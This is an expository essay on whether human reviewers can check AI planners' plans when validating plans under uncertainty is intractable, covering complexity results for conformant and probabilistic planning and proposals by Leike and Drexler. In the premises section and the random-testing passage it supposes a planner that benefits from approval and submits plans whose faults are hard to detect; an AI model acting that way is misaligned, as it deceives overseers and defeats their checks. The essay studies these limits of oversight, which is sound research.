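# Does human review still make sense when checking a plan under uncertainty is itself intractable?

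## Plans, reviewers and the complexity classes involved

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action in advance. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and returns a plan for reaching the goal. When the planner is better at this than the people using it, a common idea for keeping them in charge is to have a person, the reviewer, accept or refuse each plan before any of it is carried out.

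The split between planning and review is useful only if reviewers can judge plans they could not have devised. The usual reason to think they can is that checking a plan is easier than finding one. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, makes this claim precise. But when a plan has to cope with uncertainty about the world, computer scientists believe that checking it is also intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

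### The case for checking instead of finding

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022), then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, argued that because "evaluation is easier than generation", people could hand most alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) to AI systems and keep the evaluation for themselves. His examples include spectators who can tell which side is winning at professional football but could never play it, buyers who compare smartphones they could not build, and employers who judge work in a fraction of the time it takes to do. For formal problems, he notes that most computer scientists believe the classes P and NP, defined below, are different.

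His only numerical example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet review committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure overstates the reviewers' reliability a little, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them.

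Leike himself lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is one's signature, and anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He adds two caveats that matter for plans. A proposal built to mislead the evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than an ordinary one, and it is an open question how much easier evaluation remains when the evaluator cannot try the proposal out. The second caveat applies to any plan awaiting approval, since nobody has carried it out yet. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he claimed the principle for "a lot of tasks that we care about", not for all of them.

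A human reviewer can use AI assistance. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described a language model that writes an entire code base, too large for a person to check reliably. A second model looks for bugs and identifies a faulty line and an input that makes it fail. The person then only has to confirm that this bug is real. Leike proposes extending this approach to assistants that help evaluate other assistants, which is called recursive reward modelling.

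Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes organising AI systems around the same split. In his "open agency" model, generative models produce many different plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps under continued monitoring. He has in mind tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Any of these roles, including the planner's, could go to an arbitrarily capable system. The planner produces written descriptions of its plans, which people can interpret "with caveats", and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. The approach depends on evaluators who can tell a good plan from a bad one, but he does not estimate how hard their job would be.

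### What a plan is and what it means to check one

A planning problem has four parts. State variables are facts that are either true or false, such as "the red block is on the green block", and a state settles every one of them. An action has a precondition (facts that must hold before anyone can take it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). The initial state is how things stand at the start, and the goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end. In the notation of Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification*, a state *s* is the set of facts true in it. An action *a* is applicable if prec(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state

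*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) and add(*a*) are the facts that the action removes and adds.

A planning problem can be uncertain because there are several possible initial states or because actions have random effects. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) studies random effects, where *t*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. A plan's success probability is then its chance of reaching the goal, and the question is whether this exceeds a required threshold θ. The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Planning researchers call it conformant if it reaches the goal from every possible initial state without any observations along the way. Other plans branch, so the next action depends on what has happened so far.

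Plan validation is the problem of deciding whether a given plan meets its goal in a given model of the world. When the goal is a success probability, this is usually called plan evaluation. Plan generation is the problem of finding a plan that meets the goal. Its yes-or-no version, plan existence, is the problem of deciding whether a given planning task has a plan (Helmert and Röger, 2025, *Computational Complexity of Planning*). All of these problems take the model as given, so a plan that passes validation can still fail if the model leaves out something like a locked door.

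The description of a planning problem can be far shorter than a list of its states, and complexity theory measures time against the length of the description. *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling* (Rintanen, 2016) illustrates this with toy blocks that an agent can stack or put on a table. The list of actions grows roughly with the cube of the number of blocks, but the number of possible arrangements grows much faster, from 13 for three blocks to 501 for five and 4,596,553 for nine.

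Plans can also be much longer than the problem's description. Helmert's *AI Planning* gives the exact limit for problems with a known start and predictable actions. A task with *n* state variables has a plan if and only if it has one of at most 2^*n* − 1 steps, because there are only 2^*n* states and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice. For 30 variables the limit is 1,073,741,823 steps. No reviewer could read a plan of that length, and for larger *n* no planner could write one down. Littman and colleagues consider only plans whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the problem's description, reasoning that knowing a plan exists is of little use if nobody can express it. The same restriction suits the question of review, because without it a check could take time proportional to the plan's length and still take far too long to finish.

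The limit also means that finding a plan is not much harder than deciding whether one exists. If a procedure for answering existence questions reports that a *k*-step plan exists (a do-nothing action can pad out shorter plans), a planner can use it to find one step by step. For the first step, the planner asks about each action in turn whether some *k*-step plan begins with it, and keeps the first action that gets a yes. It chooses each later step the same way, with the earlier steps fixed. With *m* actions, this takes at most *km* + 1 questions, or 1,001 for a plan of 50 steps drawn from 20 actions.

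Each of those questions is about whether a plan exists. When the starting state is known, one applies the chosen action and asks whether a plan exists from the resulting state. Under uncertainty, one can add a step counter that makes the goal unreachable if the plan departs from the steps already chosen. Complexity theorists call this technique self-reduction, and Littman and colleagues use it to conclude that generating a plan takes only polynomially many calls to a procedure that decides existence. Conversely, a method that finds a plan whenever there is one, and reports failure otherwise, also decides existence. A comparison of validation with existence can therefore fairly be read as a comparison of checking a plan with finding one.

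### Seven classes of question

A complexity class groups yes-or-no questions that need similar resources. This section uses seven classes, each with a logical form built from "there is", "for all" and "for most". In the table, *x* is the problem's description, *R* is a test that a program can run in polynomial time, and the other letters are strings of polynomial length, such as a plan or a list of unknown facts. The last column applies each form to the same formula, "*a* and (*b* or *c*)", whose three variables can each be true or false.

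| Class | What it contains | Logical form | Asked of "*a* and (*b* or *c*)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that a program can settle in polynomial time | *R*(*x*) | Is it true when *a* and *b* are true and *c* is false? Yes |
| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | there is *y*: *R*(*x*, *y*) | Do any values make it true? Yes |
| coNP | Questions where every "no" has such a proof, for instance a counterexample | for all *y*: *R*(*x*, *y*) | Do all values make it true? No |
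| Σ2P | Questions whether some choice passes the test against every response | there is *y*, for all *z*: *R*(*x*, *y*, *z*) | Is there an *a* that makes it true for all *b* and *c*? No |
| PP | Questions whether more than half of all cases pass the test | for most *y*: *R*(*x*, *y*) | Do most values make it true? No, 3 of 8 |
| NP^PP | Questions whether some choice passes the test in more than half of the cases left open | there is *y*, for most *z*: *R*(*x*, *y*, *z*) | Is there an *a* that makes it true for most *b* and *c*? Yes, 3 of 4 |
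| PSPACE | Questions that a program can settle with polynomial memory, however long it takes | there is *y*₁, for all *y*₂, there is *y*₃, and so on | Is there an *a* such that for all *b* there is a *c* that makes it true? Yes |

The formula becomes a planning problem if *a* is the planner's decision and *b* and *c* are facts outside its control. The best plan is then to make *a* true. It fails only when *b* and *c* are both false, so no plan works in every case. If *b* and *c* are fair coin tosses, the best plan succeeds with probability 3/4. In the PSPACE row, *c* is instead a second decision, taken after seeing how *b* turned out, and success is certain. Eight cases can be checked by hand, but 100 variables give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the difficulty is finding a method that does not go through them all.

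An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers any question in a given class in one step. NP^PP is the class of problems that an NP computation could solve with an oracle for PP. Similarly, Σ2P is the class of problems that an NP computation could solve with an oracle for NP. An oracle for NP also answers coNP questions, because the computation can reverse each yes or no.

A general way to decide whether a plan exists is to guess one and then query an oracle to check whether it is valid. Littman and colleagues use this method in their main results, though they need other techniques for partially ordered plans, which leave the order of some steps open. If validation belongs to some class C, existence belongs to NP^C. Finding a plan thus adds one existential quantifier ("there is a plan such that") to the validation problem. As far as complexity theory can express it, the reviewer's advantage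 over the planner is not having to deal with that quantifier.

### Completeness, and what nobody has proved

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Complete problems are the hardest in a class, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Deciding whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true is complete for NP. Deciding whether most assignments do, a problem called MAJSAT, is complete for PP when the formula is in a standard form that joins "or" clauses with "and". Littman and colleagues introduced E-MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether a given subset of the variables can be set so that most assignments to the rest make the formula true, and proved it complete for NP^PP.

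Completeness for a complexity class concerns the worst case. If a validation problem is coNP-complete and coNP differs from P, then every checking method that always gives the right answer must be slow on some plans. This does not establish how many such plans there are or whether a particular planner would ever submit one.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside PP. PP and Σ2P lie inside NP^PP, which lies inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXP, the class of questions that a program can settle in exponential time. Of these classes, only EXP has been proved to differ from P. Littman and colleagues therefore call EXP-complete problems provably intractable and say the smaller classes may equal P, though few believe they do. Rintanen makes the same point about PSPACE, and adds that for practical purposes one can assume NP and PSPACE differ.

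So both halves of the problem of review depend on conjecture. The first conjecture is that coNP-complete and PP-complete checks are intractable. Nobody has proved that coNP differs from Σ2P or PP from NP^PP, so it is also a conjecture that finding a plan under uncertainty is harder than checking one. If P equaled NP, which hardly anyone expects, both coNP and Σ2P would shrink to P, and people could check and find conformant plans of polynomial length in polynomial time. The classes are also coarse. Rintanen notes that the best algorithms for the hardest problems in NP, coNP and PSPACE all take exponential time in the worst case, yet finds big practical differences between NP and coNP on one side and PSPACE on the other.

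### The baseline: a known start and predictable actions

The claim that checking a plan is easier than finding one seems most plausible in classical planning, where the initial state is known and every action has one certain result. Suppose a red block sits on a green one, a blue block stands beside them, and the goal is to have green on blue. The plan is to move red to the table and then green onto blue. A checker confirms that nothing is on red, simulates moving it, confirms that nothing is now on green or blue, simulates moving green, and compares the result with the goal. If the plan reversed the two moves, the check would stop at the first step because red would still be on green.

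The work of validating a plan grows in proportion to the number of steps and the size of the action descriptions. Validation is therefore in P, a result that Lin and colleagues call obvious and that working verifiers such as VAL rely on. Finding a plan of at most *k* steps is NP-complete if *k* is written in unary, as a row of *k* strokes. This condition serves the same purpose as the limit on plan length. In binary, a 30-digit number can represent a plan of a billion steps, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

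The problem is in NP because a valid plan is a short proof that a plan exists, and it can be checked quickly. The problem is NP-hard because planning problems can encode logical formulas. Consider a formula made of several clauses, each of which needs at least one true term. In the encoding, the planner has two actions for every variable, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false, and can use only one of the two. Other actions mark a clause as satisfied, each with the precondition that a particular term in the clause is true. The goal is to mark every clause. For *n* variables and *m* clauses, a plan of at most *n* + *m* steps exists exactly when some values make the formula true, so a fast planner could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

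Checking a plan can take far less work than finding one. Checking a plan of 20 steps takes 20 rounds of looking up preconditions and updating facts. If each step allows 10 actions, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second could need more than 3,000 years. Real planners do not try every sequence. Sequential plans in practice are often of polynomial size, as Rintanen observes, and good heuristics (rules of thumb that steer the search) solve many NP-complete problems effectively. Even so, checking a plan in this setting takes little computation however hard the plan was to find, and the argument for review depends on that.

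Under uncertainty, plan validation is no longer in P. With *n* unknown facts, a plan may face 2^*n* different starting states, and running it from one of them gives little information about the others. For fixed plans that must work in every case, validation is coNP-complete and deciding whether such a plan exists is Σ2P-complete. For plans that must reach a given success probability, the corresponding classes are PP and NP^PP. In both cases, existence still adds one existential quantifier ("there is a plan") to validation.

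### The argument for human review

Supporters of review want to conclude that a person can responsibly decide whether a plan goes ahead, even when the planner is much better at planning than they are. The argument from the complexity results to this conclusion requires four premises.

1. **Validation is easier than generation.** This is Leike's principle applied to plans. With a known start it holds if P differs from NP, and under uncertainty it needs the further separations that nobody has proved.
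2. **An easier task is one the reviewer can do.** In the baseline case this is close to true, because a check in P is usually within reach of a person with a computer. It does not follow from the word "easier", since one intractable problem can be easier than another.
3. **This holds for the plans the planner actually submits.** Completeness describes the worst plans that anyone could submit. A planner built to explain itself might produce plans that are much simpler to check, while one that gains from approval might produce plans whose faults are unusually hard to see, which is Leike's caveat about misleading proposals.
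4. **What the reviewer then does is still human review.** In Leike's code example a machine finds the bug and a person confirms it. If the machine reports no bug, the person has nothing to confirm, and the approval depends on how thoroughly the machine looked.

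## Plans that must work in every case

A conformant plan has to succeed without anyone checking its progress. Fandinno, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Planning with Incomplete Information in Quantified Answer Set Programming* with a cleaning robot in a corridor of two rooms. The robot starts in the first room and does not know which rooms are dirty, so there are four possible initial states. The plan "sweep, go to the next room, sweep" works from all four, because sweeping a clean room does no harm.

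Now suppose exactly one of the rooms has people in it, the robot does not know which, and it must not sweep an occupied room. There are eight possible initial states and no conformant plan. Any fixed sequence that includes a sweep would sweep an occupied room in some of those states, and a sequence without a sweep would leave dirty rooms dirty. A robot that could check the first room for people before deciding would have a plan, but the plan would branch depending on what the robot found.

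### A robot that does not know where it is

In *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*, Fang, Zhan and colleagues use a slightly larger example. A robot without sensors stands somewhere on a 5 by 5 grid and has to reach the centre. It can move left, right, up or down, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. One solution is to move left four times, up four times, right twice and down twice.

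Ten true-or-false facts describe the robot's position, five for the column and five for the row. The moves have conditional effects, which depend on the robot's current state. Moving left takes it from column 4 to column 3 but does nothing in column 1. The plan is the same wherever the robot starts.

A reviewer could check this plan by simulating all 12 moves from each of the 25 starting cells, which makes 300 moves in total. The reviewer could also use a shorter argument. Moving left four times brings the robot to column 1 from any column, and moving up four times brings it to row 1 from any row. After these eight moves it is in the top left corner wherever it started, and the last four moves take it to the centre.

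Suppose the planner submits the same plan with only three leftward moves. A robot that starts in columns 1 to 4 still reaches column 1. A robot that starts in column 5 gets only as far as column 2, so the two moves right take it to column 4, one cell to the right of the centre. The plan fails from the five cells in column 5 and works from the other 20. The reviewer can reject it by simulating its 11 moves from just one of those five cells, such as the top right corner.

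### Why validation is coNP-complete

In *Sampling Strategies for Conformant Planning*, Grastien and Scala (2018) report that validating a conformant plan is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because every invalid plan has a short counterexample that can be checked in polynomial time. The counterexample is an initial state, which is a list of true and false facts no longer than the problem's description. To check it, a program confirms that the description allows this state, then simulates the plan from there to see whether an action's precondition fails or the final state doesn't meet the goal.

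Planners use the same reasoning to search for counterexamples. *Computing Superior Counter-Examples for Conformant Planning* (Zhang, Grastien and Scala, 2020) uses a logical formula with a variable for each fact at each point in time. The formula requires that the first state is a possible initial state, each later state follows from the one before by the plan's next action, and either some precondition fails or the goal is false at the end. The plan has a counterexample exactly when some values make the formula true, and the values for the first point in time are that counterexample. For the grid plan, ten facts at 13 points in time give 130 variables. SAT solvers, which are programs that search for such values, often handle these formulas quickly, but no known method always does.

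The other half of the result is that validating a plan is coNP-hard. One proof starts from a formula that joins several terms with "or", where each term joins variables or their negations with "and". Deciding whether such a formula is true for all values of its variables is coNP-complete. In the matching planning problem, the variables are unknown facts, so every combination of values is a possible initial state. A light is off at the start, and an action called "test" turns it on if any of the terms is true. The goal is to have the light on, and the plan to validate is the single step "test". This plan is valid exactly when the formula is true for all values.

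With the formula "(*a* and *b*) or (not *a*) or (not *b*)", the light goes on in all four initial states. Without the last term, the light stays off when *a* is true and *b* is false, so that state is a counterexample. A method that validated one-step plans quickly in every case would therefore solve every problem in coNP quickly. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* contains a similar result for a richer planning language, in which validation stays hard even when the plan's length is fixed.

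A very short plan can still be hard to validate because of the number of initial states. If the description lists them one by one, or if there are only polynomially many, a checker can run the plan from each and validation is in P. This holds for larger grids too, because an *n* by *n* grid has 2*n* facts and only *n*² starting cells. But *n* independent unknown facts give 2^*n* initial states. A machine that ran the plan from a million initial states per second would need about 13 days for 40 unknown facts and about 38 billion years for 80.

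Validation is not always hard, even with exponentially many initial states. Grastien and Scala use a measure called width, which is the largest number of uncertain variables that can affect any single precondition or part of the goal. If one variable records the grid robot's column and another its row, the width is one, because neither variable affects the other. A checker can therefore test the five columns and the five rows separately. On a similar grid with 20 dimensions, it would need only 100 such tests for about 95 trillion starting cells. In the example with the light, every variable can affect the goal, so the width is as large as it can be and the checker cannot use this shortcut.

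### Why finding a plan is Σ2P-complete

The reviewer has to check whether a given plan π works from every initial state *s*. The planner also has to choose the plan, so it must determine whether there is a single π that works from every *s*.

If the plan can have at most polynomially many steps, the second question belongs to Σ2P. An NP computation can guess the plan and then use an NP oracle to check whether it has a counterexample. The plan is valid if there is none.

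The proof of hardness extends the example with the light. It starts from a formula with two groups of variables, *x* and *y*. Deciding whether some values for *x* make the formula true for all values of *y* is Σ2P-complete. The *y* variables become unknown facts, as before. The *x* variables become facts that are false at the start, and the planner has an action to make each one true. The "test" action again turns the light on if the formula is true, but the planner can use it only once. A valid plan first sets some of the *x* variables and then tests, and such a plan exists exactly when the right values for *x* exist.

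The restriction to a single test is essential. Take the formula "(*x* and *y*) or (not *x* and not *y*)", which is true when *x* and *y* are equal. No fixed value of *x* makes it true for both values of *y*. If the planner could test twice, it could test first with *x* false and then with *x* true. The light would go on at the first test if *y* is false and at the second if *y* is true, so the planner would have a valid plan for a formula that should not have one.

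Fandinno and colleagues place these problems on the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which each level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". If the plan's length is bounded, planning with a known start is on the first level and conformant planning is on the second. If the plan can also branch on observations, each observation can add another alternation, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

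So far every action has had one certain result in each state. If actions can have several possible outcomes, a counterexample is an initial state together with a list of what happened at each step. This list is still short and a program can still check it quickly, so validation stays in coNP and existence stays in Σ2P. *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, by Haslum and Jonsson, shows that a program can decide with polynomial memory whether a conformant plan of polynomial length exists, but leaves open whether this problem is also hard for PSPACE. Since the problem is in Σ2P, it could be hard for PSPACE only if Σ2P and PSPACE were equal, which few researchers expect.

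The problem does get harder if it is difficult to tell whether an action is possible. Some planning languages do not list an action's effects. They give rules that the next state must satisfy, and deciding whether any state satisfies them can itself be NP-complete. To validate a plan, a checker must then show that, for all initial states and all outcomes so far, there is a permitted next state. This raises validation to Π2P, the class of questions of the form "for all *y*, is there a *z*?" Deciding whether a plan exists rises to Σ3P, where the form is "is there an *x* such that for all *y* there is a *z*?" *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that validation is Π2P-complete and plan existence is Σ3P-complete in the general case. In a restricted case called "proper", it proves that they are coNP-complete and Σ2P-complete. The existence results assume a fixed plan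 length.

In both cases, finding a plan therefore takes one more quantifier than validating one. But how the actions are described can make the reviewer's task one level harder, even if the plan is the same. A reviewer therefore has good reason to insist on a description in which a simple test shows whether each action is possible.

### Refuting a plan and certifying one

Because validation is in coNP, it is much easier to convince a reviewer that a plan is bad than that it is good. Anyone who knows a counterexample can show it to the reviewer, who only has to simulate the plan once. The reviewer does not have to trust whoever found it, so even unreliable critics can be useful.

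A valid plan may have no evidence of this kind. If every valid plan had a short proof that it is valid, which a program could check in polynomial time, validation would be in NP. But validation is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ. If they are right, no system of short proofs can cover all valid plans, however capable the planner that writes them.

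Porco, Machado and Bonet (2020) ran into the same limit in *Automatic Reductions from PH into STRIPS*, which translates problems from the polynomial hierarchy into planning problems with a known start and predictable actions. A plan for the translated problem acts as a certificate, a record proving that the answer to the original question is yes. These plans can be exponentially long because problems in the hierarchy generally need exponentially long certificates. A planner could in principle certify a conformant plan this way, but the certificate would have far too many steps for a reviewer to get through, even though each step is easy to check.

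Many valid plans do have short proofs. The argument that the grid robot always passes through the top left corner takes only two sentences. A reviewer could approve only plans that come with such a proof. This check would be sound, meaning it would never let an invalid plan through. But it would also reject valid plans without short proofs, and for some problems those might be the only valid plans.

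Grastien and Scala describe another kind of evidence, called a basis. This is a set of initial states such that any plan that works from all of them works from every possible initial state. Two opposite corners are a basis for the grid. If several robots start in different cells and follow the same plan, a robot that starts to the left of another can catch up with it at a wall but never overtake it. So if the robots from columns 1 and 5 both end in column 3, every robot that started between them does too, and the same is true of rows. The reviewer can therefore check any plan for this grid with two simulations, which take 24 moves in total for the 12-step plan. Grastien and Scala note that people can do such checks by hand if the basis is small.

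The reviewer still has to know that the set is a basis. In a second version of the grid, Grastien and Scala add a wall and a swamp that the robot can never leave. The robot's row can now affect which columns it can reach, so the argument about overtaking no longer works. They also state, without including the proof, that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether dropping a state from a listed set would let in any new plans. Confirming that a shortcut is safe can therefore be harder than validating the plan without it, partly because a basis has to work for every possible plan, while the reviewer has only one to judge.

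Some problems have no small basis. In Grastien and Scala's example, an agent has to pick up and dispose of an item that could be in any of *n* places. A valid plan has to visit all of them. A plan that skips one place fails only if the item is there, so a reviewer who tests the other *n* − 1 initial states would find nothing wrong.

Random testing does not solve this when there are exponentially many initial states. If 40 facts are unknown and a plan fails in only one initial state, a million random tests have about a one in a million chance of finding it. A planner that gains from approval could submit such plans, and passing every test would then be weak evidence that a plan is valid.

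### When finding is no harder than checking

For conformant plans, the remaining gap is between coNP and Σ2P. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, but they are equal if and only if NP equals coNP.

First suppose that NP equals coNP. A Σ2P question has the form

there is *y*, for all *z*: *R*(*x*, *y*, *z*).

For any given *x* and *y*, the part that begins with "for all *z*" is a coNP question. By assumption it is also an NP question, so it is equivalent to "there is a *w* such that *R*′(*x*, *y*, *w*)", where *R*′ is a polynomial-time test. The whole question then becomes "there are *y* and *w* such that *R*′(*x*, *y*, *w*)", which is an NP question because a program can check *y* and *w* together. Σ2P therefore equals NP, and so also coNP.

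Now suppose coNP equals Σ2P. Every NP question is also a Σ2P question in which *z* plays no part, so NP lies inside coNP. Swapping "yes" and "no" turns NP questions into coNP questions and vice versa, so coNP also lies inside NP, which means NP and coNP are equal.

This leaves three possibilities.

| If | Validating a conformant plan | Finding one of polynomial length | Do all valid plans have short proofs? |
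|---|---|---|---|
| P = NP | tractable | tractable | Yes |
| P ≠ NP but NP = coNP | intractable | intractable, in the same class as validation | Yes |
| NP ≠ coNP | intractable | intractable, in a higher class | No |

Most researchers expect the last row to be the true one. It is the only row where a gap remains between coNP and Σ2P. If that gap exists, P differs from NP and no method can validate every conformant plan in polynomial time, so the gap is not evidence that checking these plans is feasible.

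The last column matters just as much for review, because the residual gap exists exactly when some valid plans have no short proof. If planners could always supply a short proof with a valid plan, finding a plan would be in the same complexity class as checking one without a proof. The usual argument for review is that finding a plan is harder than checking it. For conformant plans, this is true only if there are also valid plans that nobody can prove valid to the reviewer with a short proof.

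The gap also depends on a stronger assumption than in classical planning, where it only requires that P differ from NP. In the middle row of the table, P differs from NP, but the reviewer's task is still intractable and in no easier a complexity class than the planner's.

### Plans with no limit on their length

All of these results for finding a plan assume that the plan has at most polynomially many steps. Haslum and Jonsson proved that without this limit, deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of questions that a program can settle with an exponential amount of memory. It contains EXP, which is known to be different from P, so the intractability of finding a plan without this limit doesn't depend on a conjecture.

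The problem is so hard because the planner has to keep track of every state the world might be in. With *n* facts there are 2^*n* states, and 2^(2^*n*) sets of states. Each action turns one set of possible states into another, and a shortest plan never reaches the same set twice. Haslum and Jonsson therefore give 2^(2^*n*) as an upper limit on the number of steps in a shortest plan. With five facts, the limit is 31 steps if the starting state is known and more than four billion if it is not. At one step per second, a reviewer would need about 136 years to read a plan of that length.

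Haslum and Jonsson's hardness proof uses actions with several possible outcomes. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, shows that an unknown initial state is enough, even if every action is predictable. In his proof, the plan has to record a long computation on a tape with exponentially many cells. The planning problem is too small to store the whole tape, so it stores the contents of only one cell, chosen by the initial state. The plan has to work whichever cell that is, so it must record every cell correctly, even though the problem's description is short.

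The same combination of "there is" and "for all" appears in model checking, which uses programs to verify that a system meets a specification. Some specifications, called hyperproperties, compare several runs of a system, such as the requirement that a system's public behaviour does not reveal a secret input. *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃\*∀\* Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) proves that conformant planning can be translated into checking hyperproperties that begin with "there is a run such that, for all runs", and vice versa. In the secrecy example, a conformant plan corresponds to a run whose public behaviour reveals the secret. The translation needs no limit on the length of the plan. However, when Beutner and Finkbeiner applied it to planning problems, existing verification tools performed poorly on the results, so planners cannot yet rely on those tools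 to make the problem easier.

Measuring checking time against the length of the plan is also misleading when plans are long. If actions are predictable and a plan has at least 2^*n* steps, a checker can simulate it from every initial state in time at most proportional to the square of the plan's length. Validation is then polynomial in the size of the plan, while finding the plan is EXPSPACE-complete. In theory, this gives checking a far larger advantage over finding than the step from coNP to Σ2P does, but it doesn't help a reviewer who could never finish reading the plan.

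## Plans that must succeed with a given probability

Many plans worth carrying out can fail. A delivery company might accept a route that delivers parcels on time in 95% of cases, but a reviewer who insisted on success in every case would reject it. Deciding exactly whether a plan's success probability exceeds a threshold is a problem in a harder complexity class than checking a conformant plan. However, a reviewer can often get a good estimate of that probability from a few tens of thousands of simulated runs.

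### The sand castle

Littman and colleagues use the example of building a sand castle with two actions, digging a moat and erecting the castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2 if there isn't one yet, and leaves an existing moat as it is. Erecting the castle works with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one, because the moat keeps the waves off. A finished castle stays up, but if an attempt behind a moat fails, the moat collapses half the time.

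Take the plan "dig, dig, erect". The moat is missing after two digs only if both failed, which has probability 1/4. The plan therefore succeeds with probability

3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375,

and a reviewer with a threshold of 1/2 would refuse it. That took one short sum. Finding the best three-step plan by comparison takes eight such sums, one for each sequence of the two actions. Every probability in the example is a multiple of 1/4, so three steps can go in 4³ = 64 equally likely ways, and the table counts the ways that end with a castle.

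| Plan | Successes out of 64 | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| dig, dig, dig | 0 | 0 |
| erect, dig, dig | 16 | 0.25 |
| dig, erect, dig | 24 | 0.375 |
| dig, dig, erect | 28 | 0.4375 |
| erect, erect, dig | 28 | 0.4375 |
| erect, dig, erect | 34 | about 0.531 |
| dig, erect, erect | 36 | 0.5625 |
| erect, erect, erect | 37 | about 0.578 |

The best plan never digs. Three attempts without a moat produce at least one success with probability 1 − (3/4)³, or 37/64 (about 0.578), and each dig uses a step that could have been another attempt. Digging is still not worthwhile when the plan can observe the results. A plan that digs until a moat appears, at most three times, and then makes one attempt succeeds with probability 0.46875.

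These sums are easy because the example has only four states. A checker can carry the probability of each state forward from step to step. Littman and colleagues call a problem description that lists every state a flat representation. With a flat representation, this method evaluates any fixed sequence of actions in polynomial time, while deciding whether a suitable plan exists is NP-complete. Classical planning has the same pattern. With a compact description of *n* facts, the checker may have to carry forward 2^*n* probabilities.

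### Evaluation is a counting problem

For compact descriptions, Littman and colleagues prove that evaluating a totally ordered plan, their term for a fixed sequence of actions, is PP-complete. PP contains questions about whether more than half of all cases pass a test, and the table shows why plan evaluation fits that form. With a threshold of 1/2, a plan for the sand castle passes if it succeeds in more than 32 of the 64 cases. A threshold of 0.55 requires at least 36. Adding seven dummy cases that always fail turns this into a majority question too, since a majority of 71 is 36.

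Larger plans can unfold in too many ways to check one by one. A plan whose outcome depends on 60 coin tosses can unfold in about 10¹⁸ ways, and a machine that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 36 years.

The proof of hardness starts from MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether most assignments of values make a formula true. In the matching planning problem, a single action called "evaluate" sets every variable by tossing a fair coin and achieves the goal if the formula is then true. The plan takes this action once, so its success probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when most assignments make the formula true. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013), a conference paper first presented in 1997, uses two steps instead, first picking an assignment at random and then testing it. Both versions closely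 resemble the conformant plan that tests whether a light goes on, with coin tosses in place of unknown facts.

PP contains both NP and coNP, and plans can illustrate both containments. For any formula *F*, a plan can begin with a coin toss. It succeeds on heads, but on tails it succeeds only if random values make *F* true. Its success probability is above 1/2 exactly when some values make *F* true, so exact evaluation can answer every question in NP. For coNP, each of the *n* independent unknown facts facing a conformant plan can be treated as a fair coin toss. The plan works in every case exactly when its success probability exceeds 1 − 2^−*n*, so a conformant plan can be checked by evaluating it against a threshold extremely close to 1.

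Toda's theorem, which Seinosuke Toda published in 1991, goes much further by placing the whole polynomial hierarchy inside P^PP, the class of questions that a polynomial-time program can settle with an oracle for PP. The hierarchy includes the problem of finding a conformant plan of polynomial length, so a reviewer who could evaluate any probabilistic plan exactly and instantly could also find one quickly, by choosing which probabilistic plans to evaluate.

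The reviewer also can't reject a plan by finding a single counterexample. A plan that has to succeed 95% of the time may fail in any given run, so one failure doesn't show that it misses its threshold. If every plan below its threshold had a short refutation, PP would be contained in coNP, and since PP contains NP, NP and coNP would be equal. Short proofs for all plans above their thresholds would have the same consequence. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, some plans above their thresholds and some below have no short written proof of which side they are on. Interactive proofs, in which a reviewer questions the prover over many rounds, can still settle the question.

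### Finding a plan adds a choice to the count

E-MAJSAT plays the same role for plan existence that MAJSAT plays for plan evaluation. The planner sets the first *k* of a formula's *n* variables, and chance sets the rest. If *k* is 0, the problem is MAJSAT, and if *k* equals *n*, it is ordinary satisfiability, which is NP-complete. For values of *k* in between, the planner has to search through up to 2^*k* settings, and judging each one requires counting how many settings of the remaining variables satisfy the formula.

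Littman and colleagues turn this into a planning problem by adding one action for each variable the planner controls. A plan sets some of these variables to true and then takes the "evaluate" action, which sets the variables outside the planner's control by coin toss. A suitable plan exists exactly when the planner's variables have a suitable setting, so plan existence is NP^PP-hard. It is also in NP^PP, by the usual guess-and-check method.

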